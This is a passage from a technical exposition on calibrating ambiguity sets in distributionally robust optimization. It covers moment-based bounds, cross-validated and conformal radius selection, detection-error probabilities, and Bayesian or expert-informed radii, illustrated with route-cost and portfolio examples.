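where $F_{0.95}$ is the 95% quantile of the F distribution. With 100 records, $\gamma_1$ is 0.040 for one route and about 0.43 for twenty. The larger slack lets any one route's mean rise by 0.13, compared with the 0.056 that was enough to protect twenty separate means, because the ellipsoid also protects every weighted combination of routes. Their approximation for $\gamma_2$ gives about 4.1 for the twenty routes. Each condition then holds with probability of about 95%, so both hold together at least about 90% of the time.

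These slacks work at sample sizes where the general formula gives no values, but a planner confident that the data are normal can do better with a set of only normal distributions. If the data aren't normal, $\gamma_2$ is the less reliable slack, because rare extremes affect the sample covariance more than the sample mean. Planners can also tune both slacks on held-out data, as *Ambiguous Chance-Constrained Binary Programs under Mean-Covariance Information* (2016) suggests.

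### What remains when the moments are known exactly

As more data are collected, $\gamma_1$ approaches 0 and $\gamma_2$ approaches 1. Such a set can still contain very different distributions, as the missed-connection example showed. Kuhn and colleagues point out that some of these distributions are implausible and that ample data could rule them out.

Suppose the planner knows that the route's mean cost is exactly 0.30 and its standard deviation is exactly 0.20, and wants to bound the probability that a trip costs 0.70 or more. If 80% of trips cost 0.20 and 20% cost 0.70, the mean is $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.30$ and the variance is $0.8 \times 0.10^2 + 0.2 \times 0.40^2 = 0.04$, so this distribution belongs to the ambiguity set. The worst-case probability is therefore at least 20%.

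It can't be higher. Take the quadratic function

$$q(z) = \left(\frac{z-0.20}{0.50}\right)^2,$$

which is never negative and is at least 1 whenever $z$ is 0.70 or more. The probability of such a trip is then at most the expected value of $q$. That expected value depends only on the mean and variance, and for every distribution in the set it is at most $(0.04 + 0.10^2)/0.25 = 0.20$.

A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives about 2%. (It puts some probability below zero, so it can only approximate the costs of real trips.) In general, the worst-case chance of a cost at least $k$ standard deviations above the mean is $1/(1+k^2)$, a result known as Cantelli's inequality, as long as the two-point distribution that attains it fits within the possible outcomes. The gap between the two grows quickly further into the tail:

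| Cost of at least | Worst case over the set | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.70 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 0.13% |
| 1.00 | 7.5% | 0.02% |

Estimation error also raises the worst-case probability of a high cost. With the slacks from Delage and Ye's formulas, the worst-case probability of a cost of 0.70 or more is 35% for 10,000 trips, 23% for 100,000 and 21% for a million. More data can't reduce it below 20%.

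Delage and Ye proved that the certificate is the lowest worst-case expected value of any quadratic function that stays above the loss. As the estimated moments approach the exact ones, the certificate therefore converges to the true value for a linear loss, such as the mean cost, or a convex quadratic loss. For a loss that jumps at a threshold, even the best quadratic can lie well above the loss at most outcomes, and more data doesn't remove that gap.

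### When the extra caution is a fault

A moment-based set discards useful information when the planner has plenty of data and the tails are well behaved. About 230 of 10,000 trips from a near-normal distribution would cost 0.70 or more. The planner could count them and conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of such a trip is below about 2.6%. The moment-based set reduces the records to two numbers and gives a bound of 35%.

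An experiment by Bertsimas and colleagues shows how this affects decisions. They simulated ten independent assets, each with a mean return of 0% and a standard deviation of 1%. The higher-numbered assets had a small chance of a very large loss. The planner wanted the portfolio with the highest 10% worst-case return, the level that returns fall below one time in ten.

One of their sets, based on earlier work by Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, bounds only the mean and covariance. The ten assets are indistinguishable under this set, so the planner held about the same amount of each. With 500 recorded returns, the certificate was −1.125%, while the portfolio's true 10% worst-case return was −0.416%. In a run with 2,000 returns, the two figures were −1.306% and −0.417%. Even with exact moments, the certificate for an equal split would be about −0.95%.

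The loose certificate did not lead to a bad portfolio. Over 100 simulated datasets of 500 returns, the portfolio's true 10% worst-case return averaged −0.397%, slightly better than the −0.411% from a set that can account for skewed returns. But when Bertsimas and colleagues used Delage and Ye's set, which also limits the possible returns, the planner put everything in the first asset. That asset can never lose more than 1.095%, which gave it a better certificate than the loose ones for diversified portfolios. Its true 10% worst-case return was also −1.095%, more than twice the loss from an equal split.

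### When it is wanted

Sometimes the planner has only the mean and standard deviation, for example when a supplier publishes only summary statistics or an expert provides them directly. The planner then has no data on which to centre a Wasserstein or KL ball. In the route example, 20% is the right bound for this planner, because any smaller bound would be wrong for at least one distribution consistent with what the planner knows.

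The set is also useful when the shape of the tail is uncertain. The route with the bridge has a mean of 0.307 and a standard deviation of about 0.070. Among all distributions with these moments, the highest probability of a trip costing 1 is exactly 1%, which is the true probability. A normal distribution with the same moments would assign almost no probability to a closure.

This protection depends on reliable moments. The standard deviation of 0.070 comes entirely from the closures, so a planner has to get it from a long record or some other source. A short record without a closure gives a standard deviation of zero, and no choice of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ can correct that.

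A planner who knows something about the tail can add that information to the set. For example, if the distribution of trip costs has a single peak, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers the 20% bound to 8.9%. Li and Xing instead choose a core region that contains the typical records and limit the expected distance of outcomes from it. If the route's core region runs from 0 to 0.60, every trip costing 0.70 or more lies at least 0.10 outside it, so limiting the expected distance to 0.01 caps the chance of such a trip at 10%. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, propose a compromise between trusting a single distribution and guarding against all of them. Their set has one parameter for how optimistic the planner is and another for the shape of the ambiguity.

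## Choosing the radius with held-out data

A planner can avoid the constants and large-sample formulas of the earlier methods by testing candidate radii on data not used to choose the plan. Tuning the radius for low average cost often makes it too small for the certificates to be valid. Tuning for validity gives a larger radius, but confirming that the certificates are valid takes more data than one record usually supplies.

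### Holdout and cross-validation

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe two standard procedures. In the holdout method, the planner:

- splits the record into a training part, often 80% of it, and a validation part
- solves the robust problem on the training part for each radius on a list
- computes each resulting plan's average cost on the validation part
- picks a radius with the lowest average, and keeps the plan and certificate that go with it.

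The final plan then rests on only 80% of the data. In k-fold cross-validation, the planner uses all of it:

- Split the record into k equal parts.
- Run the holdout method k times, each time with a different part for validation.
- Average the k chosen radii.
- Solve the problem once more on the whole record, using the average radius.

This takes about k times as much computation.

With five folds and 100 trips, each fold's radius suits an estimate from 80 trips, but the final estimate uses all 100. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn leave the radius unchanged, which is slightly too cautious. In their simulations the tuned radii shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, which suggests multiplying a Wasserstein radius by $\sqrt{80/100}$, or about 0.89, so a radius of 0.050 would become 0.045. The effect of a KL radius grows with its square root, so the matching factor is 0.8, and a radius of 0.020 would become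 0.016. Any part of the radius meant to cover changes in the world should stay the same, because more data doesn't reduce that risk.

Held-out cost can guide the choice only if the radius changes the plan. For the routes, changing the Wasserstein radius never changes the plan, so every radius has the same held-out cost. The procedure can then select any radius, including zero. At zero, the certificate for a fixed route is valid only about half the time. Guo found the same problem in the stock-ordering simulations, where all seven candidate radii tied in each of 100 validation settings.

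A KL radius can change the plan, because the planner switches to the steadier second route when the radius exceeds about 0.056. With 20 held-out trips on each route, the first route, which is better on average, has the lower held-out average about 86% of the time, and the planner then picks a radius below 0.056. These radii all tie because they give the same plan, so it is sensible to take the largest, which raises the certificate.

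### The portfolio experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tried these procedures on a simulated market of ten assets. Each asset's return was the sum of a factor common to all assets and one specific to that asset. Average returns ranged from 3% to 30%, and assets with higher average returns also had more risk. The planner minimized the average loss plus ten times the average loss in the worst 20% of cases. The candidate radii were zero and 27 values from 0.001 to 0.9, and a finer or wider list made little difference. Each result came from 200 simulated datasets.

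As the radius grew from zero, the true cost of the chosen portfolio first fell and then rose. The share of valid certificates never fell as the radius grew, and it climbed steeply towards 100% near the radius with the lowest true cost. This pattern held in all the simulations, though the researchers could not prove that it always holds.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found that tuning the radius for cost can sacrifice reliability, even when they picked the best radius using the true distribution.

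With an 80/20 holdout split, the robust portfolios generally had a lower true cost than portfolios chosen with no ambiguity set. Five-fold cross-validation lowered the true cost slightly further and made the certificates much more reliable. One likely reason is that a single split can yield a radius near zero by chance, while the average over five splits is rarely that small.

### Why average cost favours small radii

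Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, explain why average cost is a poor guide. They study an adversary who can reweight the record but pays for doing so:

$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,Z)] - \tfrac1\delta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\Big\} \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(x,Z)] + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}[\ell(x,Z)].$$

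A larger $\delta$ penalizes reweighting less, so it acts like a larger radius. The approximation holds for small $\delta$, and other smooth divergences change only the factor multiplying the variance. A slightly robust planner therefore minimizes the mean cost plus a small penalty on the variance of the cost.

At $\delta = 0$ the plan minimizes the mean, so the mean is flat there: a small change in the plan hardly affects it. The variance is usually not at its own minimum, so it responds straight away. With N records, the changes in the mean and variance of the out-of-sample cost are roughly

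$$\Delta\text{mean} \approx a\delta^2 + \frac{b\,\delta}{N}, \qquad \Delta\text{variance} \approx -v\,\delta,$$

where $a$ and $v$ are positive and $b$ can have either sign. The term with $b$ arises because robustness changes how much the plan varies from one dataset to another. When $b$ is negative, a robust plan can have a lower average cost than the ordinary one, but the gain is usually small.

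A planner who sends a share $x$ of all trips through a shortcut faces this trade-off. The shortcut saves $xY$, where $Y$ is random with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, but crowding costs $gx^2/2$. The expected net saving is highest at $x = \mu/g$. Cutting that share by a fraction $s$ lowers the expected saving by a fraction $s^2$ and the variance by a fraction $2s - s^2$:

| Cut in the share of trips | Expected saving lost | Variance removed |
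|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |

The differences in the middle column are hard to detect from held-out averages. If $\sigma = \mu$, the 1% loss reaches two standard errors only with about 1,600 held-out observations. The 19% fall in variance, however, appears exactly in any sample, because every plan's saving depends on the same $Y$.

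Minimizing the formula for the mean gives a $\delta$ that is either zero or proportional to $1/N$. The margin it adds to the certificate also shrinks as $1/N$, faster than the sampling error, so it stops mattering in large samples. (The radii that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tuned shrank more slowly, but they chose one for each dataset, and their cost already gave heavy weight to bad outcomes.)

Gotoh and colleagues propose choosing $\delta$ from a mean-variance frontier instead. For each $\delta$, the planner re-solves the problem on resampled data and estimates the mean and variance of the out-of-sample result. Plotting one against the other shows how much average performance the planner gives up for each reduction in variance, as the table does for the shortcut. The planner stops where further reductions require a large loss in average performance. In their examples, the chosen values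 were typically much smaller than those implied by 90% or 95% confidence sets, but larger than those with the best mean. For some problems, tuning on the mean alone leads to no robustness.

The theory assumes large samples and a cost that is smooth and strictly convex in the plan, so it doesn't cover a choice between two routes, where the expected cost jumps by 0.05 when the planner switches. Steadier outcomes can also come with a less steady plan. In one of the paper's examples, with ten records, robustness raised the variance of the plan from 0.1 to 0.8. The frontier concerns the spread of outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee that the certificate is valid.

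### Tuning for valid certificates

A planner who needs valid certificates can tune for them directly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a bootstrap rule, which for a 90% target works like this:

- Draw 50 bootstrap resamples of the record. Each resample leaves out about a third of the records, which serve as its validation data.
- For every resample and candidate radius, solve the robust problem and compare the certificate with the plan's average cost on the records left out.
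- Take the smallest radius at which the certificate is high enough in at least 90% of the resamples.
- Solve the problem on the original record with that radius.

In the portfolio experiment, certificates were valid noticeably more often than the targeted 90% and 75% of the time. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suspect that overlap between resamples biases the rule.

For a fixed route, the cause is simpler. The rule compares the mean of a resample with the mean of the trips left out. Resampling doubles the variance of the first mean, and the second is based on only about 37 trips, so their difference has a standard deviation 2.2 times the standard error of the full record's mean. For a 95% target, the rule gives a Wasserstein radius of about 0.071, when 0.033 would be enough. This can't fully explain the portfolio results, because when Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used a similar rule to add a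 constant margin to the cost of the non-robust portfolio, its reliability closely matched the target.

To bound the probability that a portfolio beats the three riskiest assets, a planner can use a rule that takes less computation. In each fold, the planner finds the smallest radius at which the certificate reaches the held-out estimate, then averages these radii across folds. For the mean cost of the route, this rule gives too small a radius. With five folds, the radius averages about 0.020, and the certificate is valid only a little over 80% of the time. This is because the certificate in each fold only has to match one noisy estimate, which is too low about half the time.

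### Split-conformal calibration

Bootstrap resamples all come from one record. A planner who has faced many similar tasks can instead calibrate on those tasks using split-conformal prediction, which Guo adapts to Wasserstein radii.

One set of past tasks trains a model $f$ that predicts the necessary radius from features $F$ of a task, such as the number of records and their volatility. A separate set of $T$ tasks calibrates it. For each calibration task, let $R_t$ be the actual distance between the nominal and true distributions, and compute the shortfall $S_t = R_t - f(F_t)$. For a failure probability $\eta$, the radius for a new task is

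$$\hat r = \max\{0,\; f(F_{\text{new}}) + S_{(k)}\}, \qquad k = \lceil (T+1)(1-\eta)\rceil,$$

where $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest shortfall.

With 19 calibration tasks and a 95% target, $k$ is 19, so the planner adds the largest shortfall. If the new task is exchangeable with the others, meaning that their order carries no information, its shortfall is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so the set has 95% coverage. This holds even if $f$ predicts badly, although bad predictions lead to larger radii.

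The number of tasks limits how high the target can be. With 12 tasks, the new shortfall exceeds the other 12 with probability 1/13, or 7.7%, so no finite radius has a 95% guarantee. In Guo's test on real market returns, 12 calibration periods produced an infinite radius for this reason. A 99.9% target requires at least 999 tasks.

The planner also has to know the true distribution in each calibration task, which a simulator can supply and very long records can approximate. Guo notes that a model could instead predict the radius needed for valid certificates in one decision problem.

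Calibration achieved its intended coverage in Guo's controlled tests but did not improve the decisions. In the stock-ordering problems, the learned radius covered the truth 95.6% of the time before calibration and 95.5% after. In the 4,000 simulated portfolio problems, which had five assets and 25 records each, calibration raised approximate coverage from 80.9% to 95.3% and the average radius from 0.130 to 0.138. The average excess cost was 0.00329 both with and without calibration. It was the same for the balls around the observed returns, although their average radius was only 0.029.

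Guo found a similar result with real data, rebalancing a portfolio of 49 US industries every month for 18 years. The conformal correction was unavailable, so Guo used a simpler safety margin instead. The margin raised approximate coverage of the following month's returns from 77% to 94%, and the success rate in a practical check of the certificates from 87.5% to 91.7%. The annual return was 10.4% with or without the margin.

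### Validity on average and validity in each case

The conformal guarantee is marginal, so it averages over all the tasks a planner might face. Conditional validity would require certificates to be valid 95% of the time for each kind of task. If it rains on 10% of days, certificates that are valid 98% of the time on dry days and 68% of the time on rainy days are valid 95% of the time overall.

Making the set depend on covariates, such as the weather forecast, should help. Guo proves that the smallest radius with conditional coverage is the matching quantile of the distance, computed separately for each value of the covariates. But the planner has to estimate that quantile, often from few similar cases.

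Guo tested the idea by comparing sets centred on a neural network's forecast from the current covariates with sets that ignored them. Both used conformal calibration with a 95% target, and each condition had 1,000 tasks. The figures use the same rough approximation to coverage as the other portfolio tests.

| Test condition | Ignoring covariates | Using covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates within the training range | 95.3% | 94.7% |
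| Unfamiliar low values | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| Unfamiliar high values | 95.5% | 76.2% |
| Forecasting model deliberately wrong | 68.9% | 19.4% |
| All conditions together | 88.8% | 70.3% |

The sets that used covariates also led to about 10% more excess cost. Conformal calibration protects a planner only when its new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. When the tasks differed, covariates gave the forecasting model more ways to make errors. An extra safety margin raised overall coverage only to 81.4%.

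### Letting the decision's cost shape the set

Some methods go further and train the ambiguity set partly on the cost of the decisions it leads to. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a neural network to set a new radius each day for a portfolio of 20 large US companies. The training objective combined several terms, including a pinball loss that compared the radius with the size of the next forecast error:

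- Each unit by which the radius fell short cost 0.9.
- Each unit by which it was too large cost 0.1.

The pinball loss alone is lowest when the radius exceeds 90% of forecast errors. Other terms penalized large radii and poor portfolio results. Such penalties can lower the effective coverage target without the planner noticing. For example, adding a penalty of 0.1 per unit of radius to the pinball loss lowers the best radius from the 90th percentile of the errors to the 80th.

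Over 515 test days, the learned daily radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius tuned on validation data. The annual return was 26.3% with the learned radius and 27.5% with the fixed one, and the worst monthly losses were 7.0% and 7.1%. These differences in performance are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. The learned radius exceeded the forecast error on only 75.5% of days, well short of the 90% target. Even at 90%, it would have covered individual forecast errors, which is different from covering the true distribution.

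Guo attributes the shortfall to trading coverage for performance and a smaller radius. But coverage was still 75.3% without the penalty on size, and 75.0% without the training on portfolio results. Much of the gap must come from something else, such as the choice of model settings or a change in the market between training and testing. Training on portfolio results also made almost no difference to returns, but without the calibration term the radius collapsed, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

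### Reshaping the set instead of enlarging it

If the forecasting model is wrong in a systematic way, a Wasserstein ball around its forecast can only cover the truth with a radius at least as large as the model's error. Refitting the same kind of model on more data doesn't remove this minimum. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses held-out data to correct the set's position and shape:

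- For each held-out outcome, compute the probability that the model gave to values no larger than it.
- If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it understates costs, too many of them are close to 1.
- Estimate their actual distribution, and use it to build a map that moves each outcome to where the corrected forecast places it.
- Apply the map to every distribution in the ball. This moves the centre and also changes how much of the budget the adversary needs for each shift.

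Changing the distance can lower the certificate even when the centre stays the same. In an example from the paper, a buyer pays 1 per unit in advance and 20 per unit of shortage, and the corrected demand forecast is 0.80. With an ordinary ball of radius 0.015, the buyer orders the maximum of 1 and gets a certificate of 1. With the reshaped set and the same radius, the buyer orders 0.90 and gets a certificate of 0.96.

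The simulations covered four kinds of forecast error, with 100 repetitions each and between 100 and 6,400 calibration records. A separate sample of 500 outcomes, grouped into batches of ten, was used to set the radius so that certificates covered about 90% of the batch averages. Diagnostic transport generally led to lower excess cost than ordinary balls around the original or refitted forecast. Refitting did about as well when the error was a simple shift in the mean, but not when the spread or shape was wrong. Diagnostic transport helped most when about 8% of outcomes came from a separate high-cost group.

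Tuning on batches requires a margin above the true mean that a longer record doesn't reduce. Even if the planner knows that the route's true mean is 0.30, a certificate has to be about 0.381 to cover 90% of ten-trip averages.

The paper also tests the method on power outages in Indianapolis, with monthly decisions from 2017 to 2024 and radii tuned on the previous 12 months. Excess cost was lower and steadier than with ordinary balls around the original or refitted forecast, including for the longest outages. Even with a radius of zero, the corrected forecast did much better than the uncorrected sets, so much of the benefit came from correcting the forecast rather than from the ambiguity set.

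### What held-out data can confirm

To check a method's certificate validity, the planner needs repeated trials. In each one, the planner takes a fresh record, builds the set, chooses a plan and compares its certificate with its true expected cost. If the method's validity is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. Since $0.95^{59}$ is 4.8%, a method with less than 95% validity would rarely pass 59 trials without a failure. Fifty-nine straight successes therefore support 95% validity at 95% confidence. Stricter targets take many more trials:

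| Validity to confirm | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Conformal calibration needed only 19 tasks for 95% because its guarantee is weaker. The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration tasks as well as over future tasks. A random set of 19 tasks has a 38% chance ($0.95^{19}$) of giving a radius that covers fewer than 95% of future tasks. Using the largest shortfall among 59 tasks reduces that chance to 4.8%, by the same calculation as for the trials.

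A record of 100 trips supplies only one trial. Running 59 trials takes 5,900 trips to build the sets, and more to measure the true costs. Resamples don't count as separate trials, because they reuse the same trips and repeat anything unrepresentative about them. A simulator can easily produce thousands of trials, but the result may not hold for real trips. Confirming 95% validity for rainy days takes 59 trials in that weather.

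With a single record, held-out trips can still bound the true mean of the chosen plan. If the chosen route averages 0.30 on 20 held-out trips with a standard deviation of 0.20, its true mean is below about 0.377 with 95% confidence. The margin of 0.077 is more than twice the 0.033 that all 100 trips would give for a route fixed in advance. But the bound holds however many plans and radii the planner tried on the other 80 trips.

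This doesn't hold if the planner also used the 20 trips to choose the radius, because of the optimizer's curse. Validity tests have a similar problem. Suppose a planner runs 28 candidate methods through the same 59 trials and adopts one that never fails. A method with validity just under 95% passes by luck about 5% of the time. If all 28 were like this and their results were independent, at least one would pass 76% of the time. To keep this overall risk at 5%, the planner would need 124 trials to test for 95% validity and about 6,300 to test for 99.9%. Neighbouring radii usually succeed and fail together, so the real risk is lower, but the planner seldom knows by how much.

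Testing a list of radii in a fixed order avoids this correction. The planner starts with the largest radius, moves down the list as long as each radius passes, and keeps the last one that passed. The planner can end up with an invalid radius only if the first invalid one on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This works only if the planner chooses by the test alone and doesn't go back to pick the radius with the lowest held-out cost. To tune for cost as well, the planner needs a third part of the data, kept aside until the radius is final. Guo used the test tasks only once, after fixing every other choice, and the diagnostic transport simulations used another 500 outcomes for the same purpose.

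## Choosing the radius from prior knowledge and expert judgment

Held-out trips come from the same record as the trips used for planning, so we can't use them to detect an error that affects the whole record. Suppose a vehicle's logger starts late and leaves 0.04 out of the cost of every trip. The recorded costs average about 0.30, while the true mean is 0.34. With 100 trips, the usual 95% margin of 0.033 gives a valid certificate only about 36% of the time. With 10,000 trips, the margin shrinks to 0.0033 and the certificate is almost never valid.

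The size of such an error can't be determined from the record, so someone who knows the logger has to supply a figure. The same is true of winter driving when every recorded trip took place in summer. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) model an economy in which people could not discover that their model is wrong even with infinite data.

### Alternatives that are hard to detect

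The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent choose the size of a KL ball by deciding how hard its worst-case distribution should be to tell apart from the nominal one. They consider an analyst who sees N records and guesses which distribution produced them, picking the one that makes the records more probable. The detection-error probability is the average of the analyst's error rates under the two distributions. It is 50% when the distributions are identical and close to zero when they are easy to tell apart.

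QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, gives the formula for a shift in a normal mean. Let the worst case raise the mean by $w$ standard deviations:

- The records are more probable under the worst case exactly when their average lies above the midpoint between the two means.
- That midpoint is $w\sqrt N/2$ standard errors from either mean, so the error probability is $p = \Phi(-w\sqrt N/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.
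- The KL divergence between the two distributions is $w^2/2$.

Let $z_p$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. Then $w = 2z_p/\sqrt N$, and the radius is

$$r = \frac{w^2}{2} = \frac{2z_p^2}{N}.$$

For a 10% error probability and 100 trips, $z_p$ is 1.28, so the radius is 0.033 and the route's worst-case mean is 0.351. A lower error probability gives a larger radius, because the set then includes alternatives that a test would usually catch:

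| Detection-error probability | Shift in standard deviations | KL radius | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.168 | 0.014 | 0.334 |
| 10% | 0.256 | 0.033 | 0.351 |
| 5% | 0.329 | 0.054 | 0.366 |
| 3% | 0.376 | 0.071 | 0.375 |

For models without a formula, planners find the radius by simulation.

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, applied the method to a puzzle about US stocks. Stocks have returned so much more than safe assets that standard models can explain the gap only if people are implausibly averse to risk. Barillas and colleagues argue that much of this apparent aversion is doubt about the model of consumption growth. With 235 quarters of data and a 10% error probability, the worst case in QuantEcon's version lowers quarterly growth only from 0.495% to about 0.41%. Although this shift is hard to detect, QuantEcon calculates that removing the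 doubt is worth about 8.7% of consumption, compared with 0.25% for removing ordinary risk.

The error probability also makes different nominal models comparable. In QuantEcon's calculations, a 10% error probability corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 34 under one model of consumption and 168 under another, but both models imply nearly the same asset prices.

QuantEcon's examples use error probabilities of 3%, 10% and 20%. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) follows Barillas and colleagues in accepting any error probability of at least 20%. Its data have 74 observations, but it also simulates samples of 240 periods to match earlier work. For a shift in a normal mean, a 20% error probability would give a radius of 0.006 with 240 periods and 0.019 with 74, so the sample length should be chosen as carefully as the percentage.

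In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) present detection errors as a way to keep the amount of robustness empirically plausible. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) calls the method principled but warns that the detection error probability can be hard to choose. An expert may find it no easier to choose between 3% and 10% than to choose a KL radius.

A more serious objection is that the method covers only errors that more of the same data could reveal. Whatever the sample size, a 10% error probability allows a shift of 2.56 standard errors. That shift is 0.051 with 100 trips, which happens to exceed the logger's error of 0.04, but only 0.005 with 10,000 trips. The extra trips provide no evidence about the logger's error because they all contain it.

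*Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) also sets the radius by detection error, and leaves larger deviations to diagnostics and better modelling. This is reasonable if the data come from the same conditions the plan will face. However, diagnostic tests on data from summer trips, for example, cannot measure the effect of snow.

### How a prior sets the size

Experts can also contribute through a Bayesian prior. Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows how this works when there is a known, finite list of outcomes. The prior acts like a number of extra, fictitious records. If it is worth $a$ records, the ambiguity set is

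$$\left\{P : \mathrm{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, P) \le \frac{\log(1/\eta)}{N+a}\right\},$$

where $\bar P$ gives the share of each outcome among the real and fictitious records together.

For any one plan, the certificate then holds with posterior probability at least $1-\eta$. The guarantee applies to expected costs and to other measures that are concave in the outcome probabilities, such as conditional value at risk.

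For the route with 20 bins, we can use a weak prior that counts as one trip, spread evenly over the bins. The 95% radius is then 3.00/101 = 0.030, and the worst-case mean is about 0.351. The chi-square coverage radius was 0.151, which gave a worst-case mean of 0.41.

The set can be smaller because it doesn't have to contain 95% of the posterior probability. Each limit on an expected cost divides the possible distributions with a flat boundary, and the planner needs 95% of the posterior probability to be on the safe side of that boundary. Much of that probability can lie outside the set.

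Gupta finds that, at 95%, the KL version is 1.49 times as wide as the smallest convex set that gives this guarantee when data are plentiful. A standard confidence region is 1.70 times as wide as that smallest set with three outcomes and 3.41 times as wide with twenty, and the ratio grows as the square root of the number of outcomes.

The prior affects the certificate in two ways: it moves the centre of the set, and it shrinks the radius. Three priors for the route show the effect:

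| Prior | Centre's mean | KL radius | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip, spread evenly over the bins | 0.302 | 0.030 | 0.351 |
| Twenty trips, one in each bin | 0.333 | 0.025 | 0.385 |
| Fifty trips averaging 0.20, with the recorded spread | 0.267 | 0.020 | 0.308 |

The prior with one trip per bin, which statisticians call uninformative, here amounts to 20 extra trips with an average cost of 0.50. The optimistic prior is more dangerous because, if the true mean is 0.34, a confident but wrong expert moves the centre in the wrong direction and also reduces the margin for error.

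Gupta tested wrong priors on portfolios of 12 industry indices. The planner saw 300 records drawn from 72 equally likely monthly outcomes. The portfolio had to keep the average loss in the worst tenth of cases below 3%. Starting from an even prior, Gupta added more and more fictitious records of a single month. The portfolio met the limit at least 90% of the time until there were about 174 fictitious records, 58% of the number of real ones. With about 300 fictitious records, the average return fell below that of a portfolio based on a confidence region.

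These results are encouraging, but Gupta picked a month that would lead the planner to invest nothing if given enough weight. The test is therefore more informative about how much return a planner can lose through a bad prior than about the danger of an extremely optimistic one. Gupta also tried 100 random priors at each of seven strengths, and most still gave good results.

In a test on real returns from 1998 to 2014, with a limit of 6%, the smaller sets had a clear advantage:

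| Method | Average monthly return | Average loss in the worst tenth of months |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta's KL set | 0.41% | 5.95% |
| KL confidence region | −0.04% | 0.05% |
| No ambiguity set | 0.52% | 8.72% |

The confidence region was so cautious that the planner often invested nothing.

A prior can also cover outcomes missing from the record. Suppose all 100 recorded trips on the bridge route cost 0.30, and an expert adds one fictitious trip on which the bridge is closed. At the 95% level, the adversary can then raise the chance of a closure to about 5.6%. This gives a certificate of 0.339, which is above the true mean of 0.307.

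Gupta's guarantee can fail if the planner uses information outside the original record to choose between equally good plans. Gupta gives a held-out dataset as an example of such information. A confidence region protects the planner however they break the tie.

More recent Bayesian methods don't need a finite list of outcomes. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* builds sets from the posterior for standard families of distributions, and planners can build similar sets for transition probabilities.

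### Asking about physical quantities

Few experts can judge a KL divergence, but many can estimate how far demand or friction might move, and a planner can convert their estimates into a Wasserstein radius. The planner should ask how many trips a change would affect and how much it would add to the cost of each. If snow could add 0.30 to the cost of one trip in five, the radius has to be 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, and the worst-case mean becomes 0.36. For a moment-based set, the planner can ask how high the mean itself might be. An answer of 0.36 gives $\gamma_1 = (0.06/0.20)^2 = 0.09$.

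When an outcome has several components, the planner also has to decide how to compare changes in them. One option is to divide each component by the largest change the expert considers plausible, so that the largest plausible change in demand counts as much as the largest plausible change in temperature.

A radius chosen for one loss may be far too cautious for another. In the record where half the trips take 0.50, a radius of 0.06 is more than enough to push all of those trips past 0.55 and make the connection fail half the time, although the expert had in mind slower trips on only one day in five.

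Experts' stated ranges also tend to be too narrow. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey studied more than 13,300 stock market forecasts by financial executives and found that their 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, the intervals would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80% coverage. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Soll and Klayman found that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, and that the degree of overconfidence depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

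A planner could multiply an expert's range by 2.7, so that a possible increase of 0.03 becomes 0.08, but a factor estimated from financial executives may not suit a road engineer. The expert's own past answers provide a better factor. The planner divides the actual error on each of 19 past questions by the half-width of the expert's interval, then multiplies the half-width of the next interval by the largest ratio. As in split-conformal calibration, the widened interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the answer if the new question is exchangeable with the old ones. The same caution applies when experts set bounds on drift.

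Sometimes the prior knowledge is a model fitted elsewhere, such as one trained on trips in other cities. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to change the shape of the set, allowing smaller shifts in the data in directions that would change the model's predictions. As the radius grows, ordinary robust linear regression shrinks the coefficients towards zero, whereas this method can shrink them towards a multiple of the older model's coefficients. In the paper's simulations, this improved predictions from small samples.

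The set shrinks as the planner's trust in the older model grows. If the planner trusts that model completely, the adversary can't change its predictions, however large the radius. If the planner completely trusts several models that together cover every direction, the adversary can't move the data, and the problem becomes ordinary regression.
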